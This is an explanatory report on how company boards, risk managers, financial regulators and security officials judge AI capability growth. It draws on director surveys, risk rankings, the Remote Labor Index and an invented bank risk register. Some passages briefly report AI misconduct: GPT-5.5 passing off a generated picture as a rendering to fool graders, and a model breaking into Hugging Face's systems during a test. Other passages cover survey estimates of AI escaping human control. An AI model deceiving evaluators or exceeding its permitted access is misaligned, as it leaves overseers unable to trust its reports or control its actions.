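# How boards, regulators and risk managers judge AI progress, and what this means for preparedness

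## Who are the institutional risk owners, and what counts as dismissing AI capability?

An institutional risk owner is a person or body accountable for managing a risk. In a company, these are the board directors and the executives who run risk and security. Outside it, they are supervisors, such as the authorities that oversee banks, and government security officials. Few of them forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) for a living. Yet anyone who decides how a bank's customers prove their identity, or how fast a hospital patches its servers, makes an assumption, often unwritten, about what AI systems will be able to do while that decision is in effect.

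### Who decides what

A board approves strategy, sets how much risk the company will accept and holds management to account. It rarely chooses individual controls, which are measures that make a harm less likely or less severe, such as software patches, identity checks or human review. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026), a guide for directors, divides AI oversight between the full board and its committees. The full board usually handles strategy, the audit committee handles AI risks within the company's general risk process, the compensation committee handles the workforce, and the nominating committee handles directors' own education. Only 17% of S&P 500 boards have a technology committee, and 71% of directors name AI as the board capability most in need of strengthening, so most boards probably depend on what management brings them.

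A firm's chief risk officer runs the process by which staff describe, score and report risks. Its security chief decides which systems to patch first, how people log in and what to monitor. Supervisors outside the firm set standards, examine firms and order them to fix problems, so one supervisor's view of AI can shape the precautions of hundreds of firms. Security officials in national cyber agencies and intelligence services assess threats and advise everyone else on them.

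Each risk owner has to look ahead by an amount that depends on lead time, the time from deciding on a control to having it work. A security chief can push out an urgent patch in days. A supervisor who wants a new rule has to draft it, consult on it and then wait for firms to comply, which can take years. A view of AI that is good enough for decisions about patching may therefore be useless to the supervisor.

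### Capability, adoption and impact

Capability is what an AI system can do when someone uses it competently. Adoption is how widely people use it. Impact is what changes as a result, such as jobs, profits or crime. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinctions in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND. A capability first exists somewhere, probably inside the company that built it, then enters products and workflows, and then begins to have measurable effects on productivity, labour markets or security. They point out that a researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be correct.

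The gap between the stages has varied. After US factories began to adopt electricity, productivity gains across the sector took another two to four decades to appear. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch.

One series shows how fast capability alone can change. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected finished freelance jobs, most of them bought from the freelancers who had done them. Each job included the brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. They kept 240 projects, in fields such as 3D modelling, architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The median project took its freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200; a few took more than 100 hours. An AI agent, a system that works through a task by itself with software tools, gets the same brief and files. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's.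 The automation rate is the share of projects for which a majority of them decide that a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%, or about six projects. Agents submitted corrupt files, eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes, and houses that changed appearance between views. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that the new leader, Claude Fable 5 from the AI company Anthropic, scored 15.8%. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, or about 99 projects. Two other recent models, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

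Better models explain only part of the rise. For its July results, the Center for AI Safety also gave agents a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised each draft and sent it back for revision. This distinction matters less to a risk owner than to someone comparing models, because competitors and criminals will equip their agents well too.

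The index also has no projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, and Mazeika and colleagues warn that even an agent scoring 100% might do worse than people at the kinds of work they excluded. Results from other tests of real work are less dramatic. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none of the models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

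Suppose a company director had said in October 2025, "AI won't empty the freelance market in the next year, because it can't do the work." The prediction has held up fairly well. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, found demand shifting between kinds of work, with larger budgets for AI-related projects. Among employers, Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use its models, found few layoffs but reduced hiring. The director's reason held up much less well, because within thirteen months an agent could do two in five of the index's projects. Someone who checked only the prediction about impact would have found it correct and missed the error about capability.

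The risk determines which of the three a risk owner should watch. Sarma and colleagues argue that safety and security measures should follow capability, because a dangerous ability can do harm before many people have it, while labour and education policy can wait for visible effects. Business advice tends to concern adoption. PwC, for instance, tells boards to choose where to lead with AI, where to lag and where to exit, and treats lagging as a respectable choice. That is reasonable for a company's own use of AI, but a bank that chooses to lag cannot control how quickly fraudsters adopt the technology.

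### Four forms of dismissal

A dismissive capability belief is the belief that AI will not soon be able to do something that matters to the risk in question. Calling a belief dismissive does not mean it is wrong, and some dismissive beliefs prove right. People form these beliefs in at least four ways.

One way to dismiss AI capability is to treat today's abilities as fixed. Someone tries a system, watches it fail and bases a three-year plan on that failure. The first Remote Labor Index results made this mistake easy, since every agent failed more than 97% of the projects. But Mazeika and colleagues also asked evaluators to compare the agents' attempts with one another, and newer models generally came closer to acceptable work even when they failed, which a pass rate doesn't show. Personal experience can mislead in the same way. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New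 Bazooka*, judged that for most purposes Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Opus 5.5, although it scored about twice as high on the index. A director who tries each new model on meeting notes may honestly report that little has changed.

Other people expect AI capability to grow, but slowly, and they can reach that view carefully. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, scored 4.17% on the index. A forecaster who drew a straight line from the October 2025 score of 2.5% through that one would have expected at most 8% by November 2026. That forecast, though based on data, was too low by a factor of five.

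People who reject the evidence as hype are disputing the measurement, and sometimes they are right. When the Center for AI Safety tested whether an automated judge could replace the human evaluators, the judge gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while the humans gave it 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had passed off a picture from an image generator as a rendering of its 3D model, which a judge can detect only by opening the model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) add in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and that developers sometimes train their systems specifically to do well on them. When sceptics point to a specific flaw like these, someone can check whether the next result shares it. No result could count against the general claim that "it's all hype", because it doesn't identify a flaw to look for.

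The last form is the hardest to spot because the person says nothing dismissive. They accept the forecast but leave their plans unchanged. A risk owner's stated belief is what they say about AI progress, while their implied belief can be inferred from their plans, budgets and review dates. The two can differ widely. Many firms, for example, expect AGI but do not rank it as a risk. However, an unchanged plan does not prove dismissal. Sarma and colleagues note that two decision-makers with identical forecasts may reach different conclusions because they differ in goals, constraints and tolerance for risk. A board that weighed the forecast and accepted the danger has made a decision, perhaps a bad one, whereas "dismissal" is a better word for cases where nobody can explain why the plan stayed the same.

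### How a belief gets into a risk register

A risk register is an institution's list of its risks, usually with one row for each. The example here is a bank in the early 2020s that lets customers identify themselves by voice on the telephone. The caller speaks a phrase, and software compares it with a stored recording. The bank, its register and all the numbers below are invented.

| Field | Entry | What the entry takes for granted |
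|---|---|---|
| Risk | A fraudster clones a customer's voice with AI, passes the check and moves money | The voice check is the weak point |
| Likelihood | 2 out of 5 | Cloned voices will go on failing the check, as they did in this spring's test |
| Impact | 4 out of 5 | Fraudsters will have to attack customers one at a time |
| Time frame | 12 months | Nothing expected in the second year needs action now |
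| Owner | Head of telephone banking | Someone on that team follows progress in voice cloning |
| Review date | In 12 months | Cloning will not improve much before then |

To write the entry, the fraud team buys two voice-cloning tools, copies the voices of some volunteers and finds that most of the copies fail. An analyst turns this into a likelihood score of 2, using a test from the spring as a forecast for the year. The impact score of 4 also depends on an assumption about AI, since losses would be far larger if one person could clone a thousand voices in an afternoon. The bank multiplies the two scores and gets 8. Its rules require action at 12 or above, so it only monitors the risk.

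Suppose the analyst expects clones to beat the check within two years. Over that period the likelihood would be 4 and the product 16, and the bank would have to act. But the form covers only twelve months, and the analyst has nowhere to record this expectation. So the register contains an assumption of slow progress that perhaps nobody at the bank holds.

The risk's owner and review date determine who would notice a change, and when. Suppose clones begin to pass the check in month 9. The head of telephone banking, whose job is mostly about call times and staffing, finds out at the review in month 12 and orders a replacement. The bank needs 18 months to buy it, build it in and enrol customers, so the new control works from month 30, after 21 months of exposure. With quarterly reviews, the head of telephone banking would have found out in month 9, and the new control would have worked from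 month 27, only three months sooner. If the bank had acted on the analyst's forecast at the start, the control would have been ready in month 18, twelve months sooner, with nine months of exposure.

### How to find out what risk owners believe

The direct way to learn what someone expects of AI is to ask for a forecast, either a probability or a date by which AI will be able to do some task. Researchers can compare the answers with one another and, later, with events. But the answers depend heavily on wording. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A forecast also doesn't commit the respondent to anything, and the respondent may have no say over the controls.

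Many surveys ask executives to rank their risks. A ranking shows which risks compete for their attention, but it is relative, so AI can fall down the list when a war or a credit crisis pushes another risk up. A low rank also doesn't show whether the executive doubts AI's capability, trusts the controls or thinks the damage would be small.

Documents such as registers, annual reports and supervisory guidance record what an institution was willing to state officially. Lawyers and committees have usually softened the wording, and the documents go out of date. Their assumptions about AI are often implied. For example, PwC suggests that directors ask management what the workforce will look like in three years. Any answer assumes something about what AI agents will be able to do by then, but a manager can answer fully without mentioning that assumption.

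Budgets are harder to fake than stated views, because money spent on one thing can't be spent on another, but the right budget line is hard to identify. PwC compares S&P 500 companies that invest more than 0.5% of revenue in AI with those that invest less, but a company may be in the higher group because it hopes for profit, whatever it thinks about attackers who use AI. Security spending is a closer measure, but a bad year can keep it low regardless of what the security chief believes.

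The four measures would give conflicting results at the invented bank. The analyst would give an alarming forecast, the executives might rank voice fraud somewhere in the middle, the register would show an 8, and the budget would have no money for a replacement. A researcher who surveyed only the analyst would conclude that the bank expects fast progress, while one who read only the register would conclude that it dismisses AI capability.

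## What do company boards and risk managers expect AI to be able to do?

Few surveys of boards and risk managers include this question. Most of the 2026 surveys of directors and executives cover how much a company uses AI, what rules it has for AI and who oversees its use. Readers have to use those answers to infer what directors think AI will be able to do in two or five years, and the answers usually fit more than one belief.

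### What the director surveys cover

Corporate Board Member and Diligent Institute's *What Directors Think 2026* (2026) is the 23rd edition of a poll of American directors. BCG's *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory* (2026) compares directors with chief executives. Deloitte's *How boards are using AI today* (Cooper and Morrison, 2026) surveys companies about whether their directors use AI for board work. Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce* reports what directors themselves said on the same subject.

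| Survey | Who answered, and when | What the sponsor sells | Closest published question to future capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate Board Member and Diligent Institute | Over 200 directors of US public companies, autumn 2025 | A magazine and events for directors; software for boards | Whether "model-disrupting technology" is among the company's three biggest risks |
| BCG | 351 chief executives and 274 directors, at companies with revenue of $100 million or more, March 2026 | Consulting, including on AI | Whether the board "overestimates what AI can replace" (chief executives only) |
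| Cooper and Morrison | 92 public and 14 private companies, published July 2026 | Consulting and audit | None |
| Corporate Board Member | 104 directors of US public companies, mid-2026 | As in the first row | Where AI will most affect board discussions over the next 12 months |

In the autumn 2025 poll, 7% of directors (about 14 people) named technological disruption as the greatest risk of 2026, and 25% named it as the greatest opportunity. The 7% may understate directors' concern, because each could choose only one risk, and economic conditions (24%) and trade policy (18%) came first. When the same directors could choose up to three risks from a longer list, 19% included technology that upends their business model. Both questions concerned 2026, so a director who expects AI agents to do most office work by 2029 could still have chosen neither answer. Corporate Board Member and Diligent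 Institute offer two explanations for the 7%: directors may be confident that they can exploit disruption, or they may underestimate how fast competitors built around AI can overtake them.

Boards' crisis planning is better evidence of their implied beliefs. In the same poll, 27% of directors said their board's crisis planning includes AI-related risks, against 63% for cyber incidents and 51% for technology-related disruption. These categories overlap, because a board that plans for a break-in by an AI agent may call it a cyber incident. With about 200 respondents, the 27% would have a margin of error of about six points if the sample were random, but the respondents were volunteers. Asked which risks boards in general underestimate, 46% of directors chose technological or cyber risk and 24% chose AI.

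Directors' experience of AI is growing quickly but is narrow. Of the 104 directors in the mid-2026 survey, 82% had used generative AI for board work in the previous six months, up from 66% in September 2025. About 30% had used it to summarise board papers and 45% to prepare for discussions or compare competitors. Cooper and Morrison found that most companies were unsure whether their directors used AI, perhaps because directors often use it privately. Of Corporate Board Member's respondents, 49% had heard of colleagues using consumer tools. Directors who know AI mainly from summarising papers will see little of its progress elsewhere. One director had a low opinion of today's products but expected much better ones, and advised waiting because AI was probably still in its "'Myspace' days before Facebook".

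In the same survey, 79% of directors on a risk committee said generative AI was already producing moderate to severe change in their companies, compared with 54% of other directors. They were also more likely to expect it to affect discussions of risk and compliance within a year (63%, compared with 31%). The published percentages imply that only about 19 of the 104 directors sat on a risk committee, so two or three different answers would have moved that group's results by more than ten percentage points.

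In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), directors of US public companies chose up to three AI risks that most concerned them. Cybersecurity, data privacy and intellectual property came first (69%), then heavy investment without clear returns (44%) and overreliance on AI that weakens human judgement (35%). *Global Directors' and Officers' Survey Report 2026* (Ruiz, 2026), written for the insurance broker WTW, attributes boards' growing concern about AI to errors, fraud and weak governance. Most of these risks come from the company's own use of AI, and several, including wasted investment, get worse if AI turns out to be less capable than its sellers promised.

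In a National Association of Corporate Directors poll cited by Bloomberg Government's *AI Risk, Return High Among Corporate Board Priorities* (2026), nearly half of directors put AI among the five issues most likely to affect their organisation in 2026. But only about a quarter of boards discuss AI at every meeting, according to Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026). Neither figure measures how fast directors expect AI to improve.

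### Chief executives who think their boards expect too much

BCG's survey came closest to asking about capability, and its results suggest that boards are not dismissing AI. More than a third of chief executives agreed that their board overestimates what AI can replace and fails to see where it could realistically help human experts. About 60% agreed that their board is rushing AI transformation. When BCG asked what they wished their boards would do differently, more than half said boards should better understand the gap between hype and reality.

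The wording probably inflated these numbers. People tend to agree with survey statements, and BCG published no matching statement that the board *underestimates* AI. A chief executive with a sceptical board could only disagree, which is also how a chief executive whose board is about right would answer.

When a chief executive thinks the board expects too much of AI, the board may be expecting too much or the chief executive too little. The chief executives answered BCG in March 2026, before most of that year's rise in Remote Labor Index scores. A director who talked in March about replacing freelancers was wrong about what AI could do that month, but much less wrong about what it could do later in the year. BCG's statement doesn't specify a date, so nobody can score the answers as right or wrong.

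The written comments show both attitudes. One chief executive wanted the board to stop believing "fake business news" about what AI can do and how soon. One director wanted the chief executive to look beyond "what is possible today" and be ready to change the whole business model. BCG found that directors less confident in their own knowledge of AI were more likely to think their company too slow, and attributes this to fear of missing out. Wanting to move faster therefore does not always reflect a forecast of what AI will be able to do.

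### AI harms rank 30th over two years and fifth over ten

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranks 33 risks by their expected severity over the next two years and the next ten. It draws on a survey of people from business, government, universities and other organisations, conducted between 12 August and 22 September 2025. The Forum used responses from 1,302 people, of whom 1,105 scored the severity of at least some of the risks from 1 to 7. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over two years and 5th over ten, the largest rise of any risk between the two rankings.

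AI harms also came 8th for 2026 itself, despite ranking 30th on severity, because the two rankings use different methods. For the 2026 ranking, the World Economic Forum says, each respondent picked the single risk most likely to cause a material global crisis, and 4% picked AI. If four out of 100 respondents picked AI and scored its severity 7, while the other 96 scored it 3, its average would be 3.16. A risk that everybody scored 4 would rank higher on severity even if nobody had picked it as the most likely crisis. So the 8th place probably reflects the views of a worried minority, and the 30th place those of the typical respondent.

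A low rank for AI harms now and a high one later could mean that respondents expect AI to improve slowly at first and much faster later, but it also fits other beliefs. A respondent might expect very capable AI by 2027 and think that companies, armies and criminals will take years to put it to use. Another might expect serious harm within two years but record it under misinformation, which came 2nd, or cyber insecurity, which came 6th. The World Economic Forum also suggests that respondents see AI harms either as relatively distant or as part of more current risks. Only a respondent who expects AI itself to improve slowly is dismissive of its capabilities.

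AI also moves up one place because geoeconomic confrontation, such as sanctions and trade wars, falls from 1st over two years to 19th over ten. This can't explain much of AI's rise, because AI's severity score had one of the largest increases. Respondents were also calmer about technology in general over the shorter period, with 32% expecting a calm or stable technological outlook over two years and 18% over ten.

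The rankings for 2028 and 2036 don't show when between those years AI harms would become severe, which makes it hard to plan controls. If a control takes three years to build, an institution can start in 2032 for harms that become severe in 2035, but it has to start in 2026 if they become severe in 2029, while the two-year ranking still has AI near the bottom. A risk manager who treats AI's 30th place as a reason to wait is assuming the later date, perhaps without noticing.

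Many of the Forum's respondents are not responsible for managing an institution's risks. The Forum's *Chief Risk Officers Outlook* covers the right group, but it dates from October 2024, a year before the first Remote Labor Index results, so it is a poor guide to what risk officers expect now.

### Second place in the Allianz ranking

A few weeks after the Forum's survey closed, AI ranked far higher in a poll by the insurer Allianz (2026). In October and November 2025, Allianz asked 3,338 people in 97 countries and territories to name up to three of the most important business risks for the year ahead. The respondents were customers, brokers and trade organisations, along with underwriters, claims experts and other risk specialists, some of them Allianz's own staff. AI came second, named by 32%, behind cyber incidents at 42%. A year earlier it had been tenth, with 10%.

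AI can rank second in Allianz's survey and 30th in the Forum's because Allianz asked about concerns for companies, while the Forum asked about severity for the whole world. The second-place ranking doesn't show that risk managers expect AI to become very capable. Allianz gives implementation challenges, liability and misinformation as examples of AI risk, so a risk manager who expects AI to stay unreliable also has good reason to choose AI as a top concern.

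Some of the jump may come from a new label. In the previous survey, Allianz called the category "New technologies" and mentioned AI only as an example. A respondent worried about chatbots giving customers false information might well have overlooked that category. There is no way to tell how much of the 22-point rise came from the new label rather than a change in respondents' views.

Even so, the high rank suggests that risk managers don't react only to damage already done. Allianz's *AI Risk* reports so few confirmed losses from AI that claims data alone would not put it among the main causes of loss. Allianz adds that AI's part in a fraud or a cyberattack is often hard to prove, so the true losses may be higher.

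Allianz also asked which "black swan" events (rare, extreme shocks) could plausibly hit respondents' companies within five years. According to Malay Mail (2026), 51% chose geopolitical conflict paralyzing global supply chains and 47% chose a global internet outage. Allianz reports that 19% chose a quantum computing breakthrough that makes current encryption obsolete. The quantum computing answer is a forecast of what a technology will be able to do by a certain date, and surveys could ask risk managers about AI in the same way.

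### Surveys since April 2026

A Cambridge survey asked financial firms and regulators about AGI, but the questions in surveys of boards and executives published since April 2026 mostly assume that AI is becoming more capable. *BDO 2026 Board Survey* (Jaeger, 2026) reports that boards expect keeping pace with AI and other emerging technologies to be their most significant challenge. This suggests that directors don't think AI has stalled, though they may have been thinking of new products, competitors or rules rather than improvements in AI itself.

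*How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* (Jørgensen, 2026) reports that 49% of directors are already reviewing which board decisions should stay with humans as AI becomes more capable. If the questionnaire used similar wording, directors who doubted that AI would become more capable could not say so. In *Board effectiveness* (PwC and The Conference Board, 2026), 99% of executives thought boards should use AI for oversight. Because nearly all of them agreed, their answers don't distinguish those who expect a lot of AI from those who expect little.

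The closest thing to a dated forecast is a survey commissioned in September 2026 by IBM, which sells both AI agents and tools for governing them. It covered 3,221 executives at companies with at least 1,000 employees in eight countries in Europe and the Middle East. According to the Korean journalist 최 (2026) in *AI 사고는 이사회까지 갔는데⋯거버넌스 바꾼 기업은 40%*, 75% expected AI agents to have some autonomy in making decisions by 2027, and 35% already had agents in operation. Autonomy depends partly on permission, so an agent that may approve refunds below $50 has some autonomy even though the task requires little ability. Still, few executives would expect to hand over decisions to a system they thought incapable of making them.

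Only 37% of the executives said their governance was designed to expand as the use of agents grew. If everyone answered both questions, at least 38% expected agents with some autonomy but did not report having governance built for them. This resembles the kind of dismissal in which people accept a forecast but don't change their plans, though some of the executives have evidently thought about the problem. If adoption outpaced governance, 56% would continue within set risk limits, and 33% would hold back until the governance was ready. Although 80% said an AI incident had reached the board or top executives in the previous year, only 40% of companies that had experienced incidents had changed their AI policies or controls.

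### What security teams expect of attackers

Security staff are asked more direct questions, perhaps because they have to deal with AI that other people use. In a World Economic Forum survey on cybersecurity, 94% of respondents expected AI to be the most significant driver of change in the field in the year ahead, according to FM magazine's *AI vulnerabilities emerge as fastest-growing cyber risk*. Computer Weekly reports that the 804 participants included 316 security chiefs and 105 chief executives.

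The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, surveyed practitioners about what they expect AI to be able to do. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports that 52% expect autonomous AI to find and exploit software vulnerabilities faster than humans, and 45% expect AI agents to carry out attacks without human input. The published results give no date for either expectation, so someone who expects such attacks next spring is counted together with someone who expects them in 2035. All 536 practitioners worked for organisations that were using AI or planning to, so the survey leaves out the firms most likely to be sceptical.

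SANS also asked 57 security chiefs and other senior security executives about their priorities. Over the past year, 63% of them had shifted their priorities towards using AI for defence and 16% towards protecting against AI-enabled threats, although 95% of all survey respondents believed that attackers were already using AI. Bromiley concludes that leaders should treat AI attacks as a present risk. The 16% figure may overstate how much leaders neglect that risk, because a leader who made AI attacks a priority two years ago would report no shift, and using AI to detect intruders also helps protect against intruders who use AI.

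Falling concern can mislead in a similar way if researchers track nothing else. The share of practitioners worried about AI-written phishing emails fell from 83% in 2025 to 66% in 2026, while AI-generated phishing was among the attacks they most often reported seeing. Bromiley attributes the fall to people no longer describing a threat as a worry once they deal with it every week.

SANS also asked both groups, in identical wording, whether their organisation had a formal programme for managing AI risk. Half of the leaders said it did, but only 36% of practitioners agreed. Bromiley calls this 14-point gap a real difference in perception, but that is hard to be sure of with only 57 leaders. If both groups were random samples, the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 28 points. SANS surveyed the two groups separately, so some of the gap may also come from leaders and practitioners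 working for different organisations. Backslash Security, which sells security products, sponsored the study.

The disagreement is about whether a programme exists, not how capable people expect AI to become. It affects what boards hear, since directors usually learn about security from the leaders. Those leaders may be using "formal" loosely. Half reported a formal programme and 44% said their organisation was still in the early stages of writing its AI policies, but some said both.

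## What do regulators and security officials expect AI to be able to do?

Researchers have asked regulators and security officials when they expect AI to match people at everything, a question boards rarely get asked. In a survey that closed in January 2026, 28% of financial regulators expected this by 2030. In another that closed in July, the typical US national security practitioner expected it in 2032. Both groups also described institutions that were doing little to prepare, and it takes care to tell whether doubt about AI's progress is the reason.

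### Financial regulators expect less than the firms they oversee

The figures for regulators come from *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. Between October 2025 and January 2026, 628 organisations answered its survey: 203 fintechs (young, digital-first firms), 149 traditional institutions such as banks and insurers, 146 companies that sell AI to the sector, and 130 central banks and other financial authorities. The authorities include the European Central Bank, the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. About three in five are from emerging and developing economies, and the published list includes no US authority. Presumably one person answered for each organisation, so the results for regulators reflect the views of about 120 officials and may not match what their institutions have decided.

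Respondents marked each of six kinds of technology as achieved today or expected by 2030. The survey defines AGI as AI that matches humans on all tasks. Superintelligence means AI well beyond human ability. In this table, "by 2030" includes respondents who answered "today".

| | Industry | AI vendors | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and predictive analytics, by 2030 | 93% | 96% | 80% |
| Generative AI, today | 56% | 49% | 28% |
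| Generative AI, by 2030 | 91% | 94% | 76% |
| Agentic AI, today | 30% | 28% | 9% |
| Agentic AI, by 2030 | 90% | 91% | 65% |
| AGI, by 2030 | 50% | 51% | 28% |
| Superintelligence, by 2030 | 32% | 29% | 24% |
| AGI among the top five technical risks | 10% | 5% | 13% |

Regulators look far more sceptical about AGI than the firms they oversee, but many respondents seem to have been judging use rather than capability. Only 28% of regulators said generative AI, the kind that writes text and code, had been achieved, three years after the launch of ChatGPT, when such tools were plainly able to write text. They were more likely thinking of whether the technology was in proper use in finance, or in their own offices, since 48% of authorities were still exploring AI or hardly using it. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance itself describes some of these results as expectations of "deployment".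 A regulator who thinks AGI will exist in 2029 but reach banks in 2033 could reasonably have left the AGI box empty.

Regulators also gave lower answers for every technology. They were 13 percentage points below industry even on data analytics, an established technology whose progress few people doubt. Some of this difference is probably caution. Asked how AI would affect competition between financial firms, 52% of regulators said it was too early to tell or that they didn't know, compared with 24% of industry. If caution accounts for 13 points of every gap, a real disagreement of about nine points remains on AGI and about twelve on agents. This rough calculation suggests that regulators and firms are closer on AGI than their answers of 28% and 50% imply.

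The disagreement over agents is harder to explain away. About a third of regulators did not expect agentic AI to be achieved by 2030, while 52% of firms in the same survey said they were already piloting or using it. These regulators either have a demanding standard for "achieved" or know too little about what firms are doing. Their answer comes closer to dismissing AI's capabilities than any of the answers about AGI, and it matters sooner, because an agent that moves customers' money can do damage long before it matches people at all tasks.

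Some of the AGI answers look careless in the other direction. Across all groups, 39 respondents, including four regulators, said that AGI had already been achieved. At the time, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed 2.5% of the index's freelance projects. Among regulators, 33 expected AGI by 2030 and 28 expected superintelligence by the same date. Some of them probably ticked both boxes without thinking much about the difference, unless nearly all those who expect AGI by 2030 also think superintelligence will follow almost immediately.

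### Few who expect AGI call it a risk

The same organisations picked the technical risks that most concerned them, choosing up to five from a list of eight. AGI came last in all three groups. Regulators chose just over four risks on average, but only 13% chose AGI. On a combined list of 22 technical and financial risks, AGI came 21st.

At least 40% of industry respondents must have expected AGI by 2030 without naming it as a risk, since 50% expected it and 10% named it. The corresponding minimum is 46% for vendors and 15% for regulators. Regulators were the least likely to expect AGI and the most likely to name it as a risk. Vendors have an obvious reason to be optimistic about AI's capabilities and quiet about its risks, but banks and insurers don't, and the gap in their answers is nearly as large.

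The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance attributes this to "pragmatism rather than complacency". By this explanation, people are busy with existing dangers, such as leaked data, invented answers and cyberattacks, and AGI is too abstract to be a priority. This is plausible, particularly since the question was about current priorities. As in the World Economic Forum's survey, some respondents may also have recorded their worry under another heading. "Loss of human oversight" concerned 55% of industry respondents and 42% of regulators, and AI-driven cyber threats concerned 57% of regulators.

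This pragmatism is fine for a bank that can replace a control within a year, but supervisors need longer. Their plans for collecting data are a better guide to what they believe about AI than the risk ranking is. Of the 120 authorities that answered, 24% collect data on how the firms they oversee use AI, 34% plan to start within two years, and 43% have no plans to.

An authority in that 43% will start collecting data in early 2028 at the soonest. If it takes a year to gather usable data, takes another year to draft a rule and consult on it, and then gives firms a year to comply, the rule would take effect in early 2031. That timetable makes sense only if AI in finance changes little before then.

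Authorities also fail to collect data on dangers they consider real now, so doubts about AI's future do not explain the missing data. While 57% of regulators named AI-driven cyber threats as a top risk, only 13% of authorities collect data on AI-related cyber risks and defences. Half of regulators named biased algorithms, but only 5% of authorities collect data on bias. Only 9% track fraud and disinformation that use AI. Nearly half of the regulators said that a lack of training, skilled staff or infrastructure was holding back their own use of AI, and the same shortages probably hold back their oversight of how others use it. Most (79%) said that investing in supervisory tools, skills and test environments should be a priority.

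Not every authority without a plan is negligent. Rules on outsourcing, operational resilience and consumer protection already apply when a bank uses AI, and many authorities are relying on those before they write new ones. The supervisor of a small island's financial sector can telephone the banks, but the same approach would be harder to defend at an authority that oversees hundreds of firms.

In the same survey, 78% of regulators thought that AI would have a significant or transformative effect on their ability to meet their own objectives by 2030. The share who chose "transformative" was 36% in emerging and developing economies and 17% in advanced ones, although authorities in advanced economies use AI much more. Authorities may be more hopeful before they start a project, and short-staffed ones may have more to gain.

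All these answers are about a year old. They predate most of the past year's advances, including Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose skill at exploiting software flaws alarmed banks and governments in spring 2026. Regulators might well answer differently today.

### Security practitioners expect AGI around 2032

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that ran after Mythos appeared. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, questioned 111 national security practitioners and specialists between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87% work or have worked for the US government, typically for about ten years, including former under secretaries and retired generals. The respondents' fields range from diplomacy and intelligence to nuclear and biological weapons.

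The survey describes AGI-like systems as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. Each respondent gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that AGI would have arrived (the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles). Tkeshelashvili and colleagues illustrate this with an invented forecast of 2028, 2032 and 2050.

The early date ought to interest a risk owner most, and a single best guess leaves it out. Suppose an official with that forecast is responsible for a control that takes four years to build. If the official plans for 2032, work starts in 2028, when there is already a one-in-ten chance that AGI has arrived. To be ready by 2028, the official would have had to start in 2024.

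The median of the respondents' middle estimates for AGI was 2032, with 63% expecting it by then and 80% by 2035. The median date for superintelligence was 2038. The typical gap between the two was five years, though 20 respondents said the step from AGI to superintelligence would never happen. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that these dates are close to those of professional forecasters.

The outer estimates are less reliable than the middle ones. Seventeen respondents gave years that were out of order, such as a later year for a 10% chance than for a 50% chance, and two more gave all three years in reverse. The researchers corrected the order of the two reversed answers and dropped the outer years from the other seventeen. Roughly one practitioner in six struggled to express uncertainty in this form, and institutions that plan to ask their own staff for such forecasts could have the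 same problem.

Specialists also answered questions about their own fields, and their answers are more useful to a risk owner than a date for AGI. Of the 42 respondents who took the cybersecurity section, 92% said that today's AI agents can discover software vulnerabilities by themselves, and 82% said that agents match human experts at specific tasks. More than half (57%) expected AI to favour attackers over defenders.

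Only 25 people answered the section on chemical and biological weapons, so its percentages are imprecise. A third said that AI already makes biological weapons meaningfully easier to develop, and 37% expected it to do so within two to three years. In their written answers, most accepted that AI can design pathogens, but they disagreed about how much that matters. Several argued that growing, storing and spreading a pathogen is the hard part. An official who plays down the danger for this reason may still think AI is capable.

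### A one-in-three chance of losing control

Respondents also estimated the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that, at the launch event, the lead author described respondents as "very confident" that this would happen, but a median of 33% doesn't support that description.

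The wide spread may come from the wording. "Outside human control" could mean a takeover, or just one agent doing something its operators didn't intend and couldn't immediately stop. Within a week of the survey's close, OpenAI disclosed that a model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Under the second meaning, the event had already happened. Answers to a more specific question support this explanation. 26% of respondents put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050 at 10% or higher, and most of the others chose much lower figures. Many respondents evidently expect some loss of control that people will survive.

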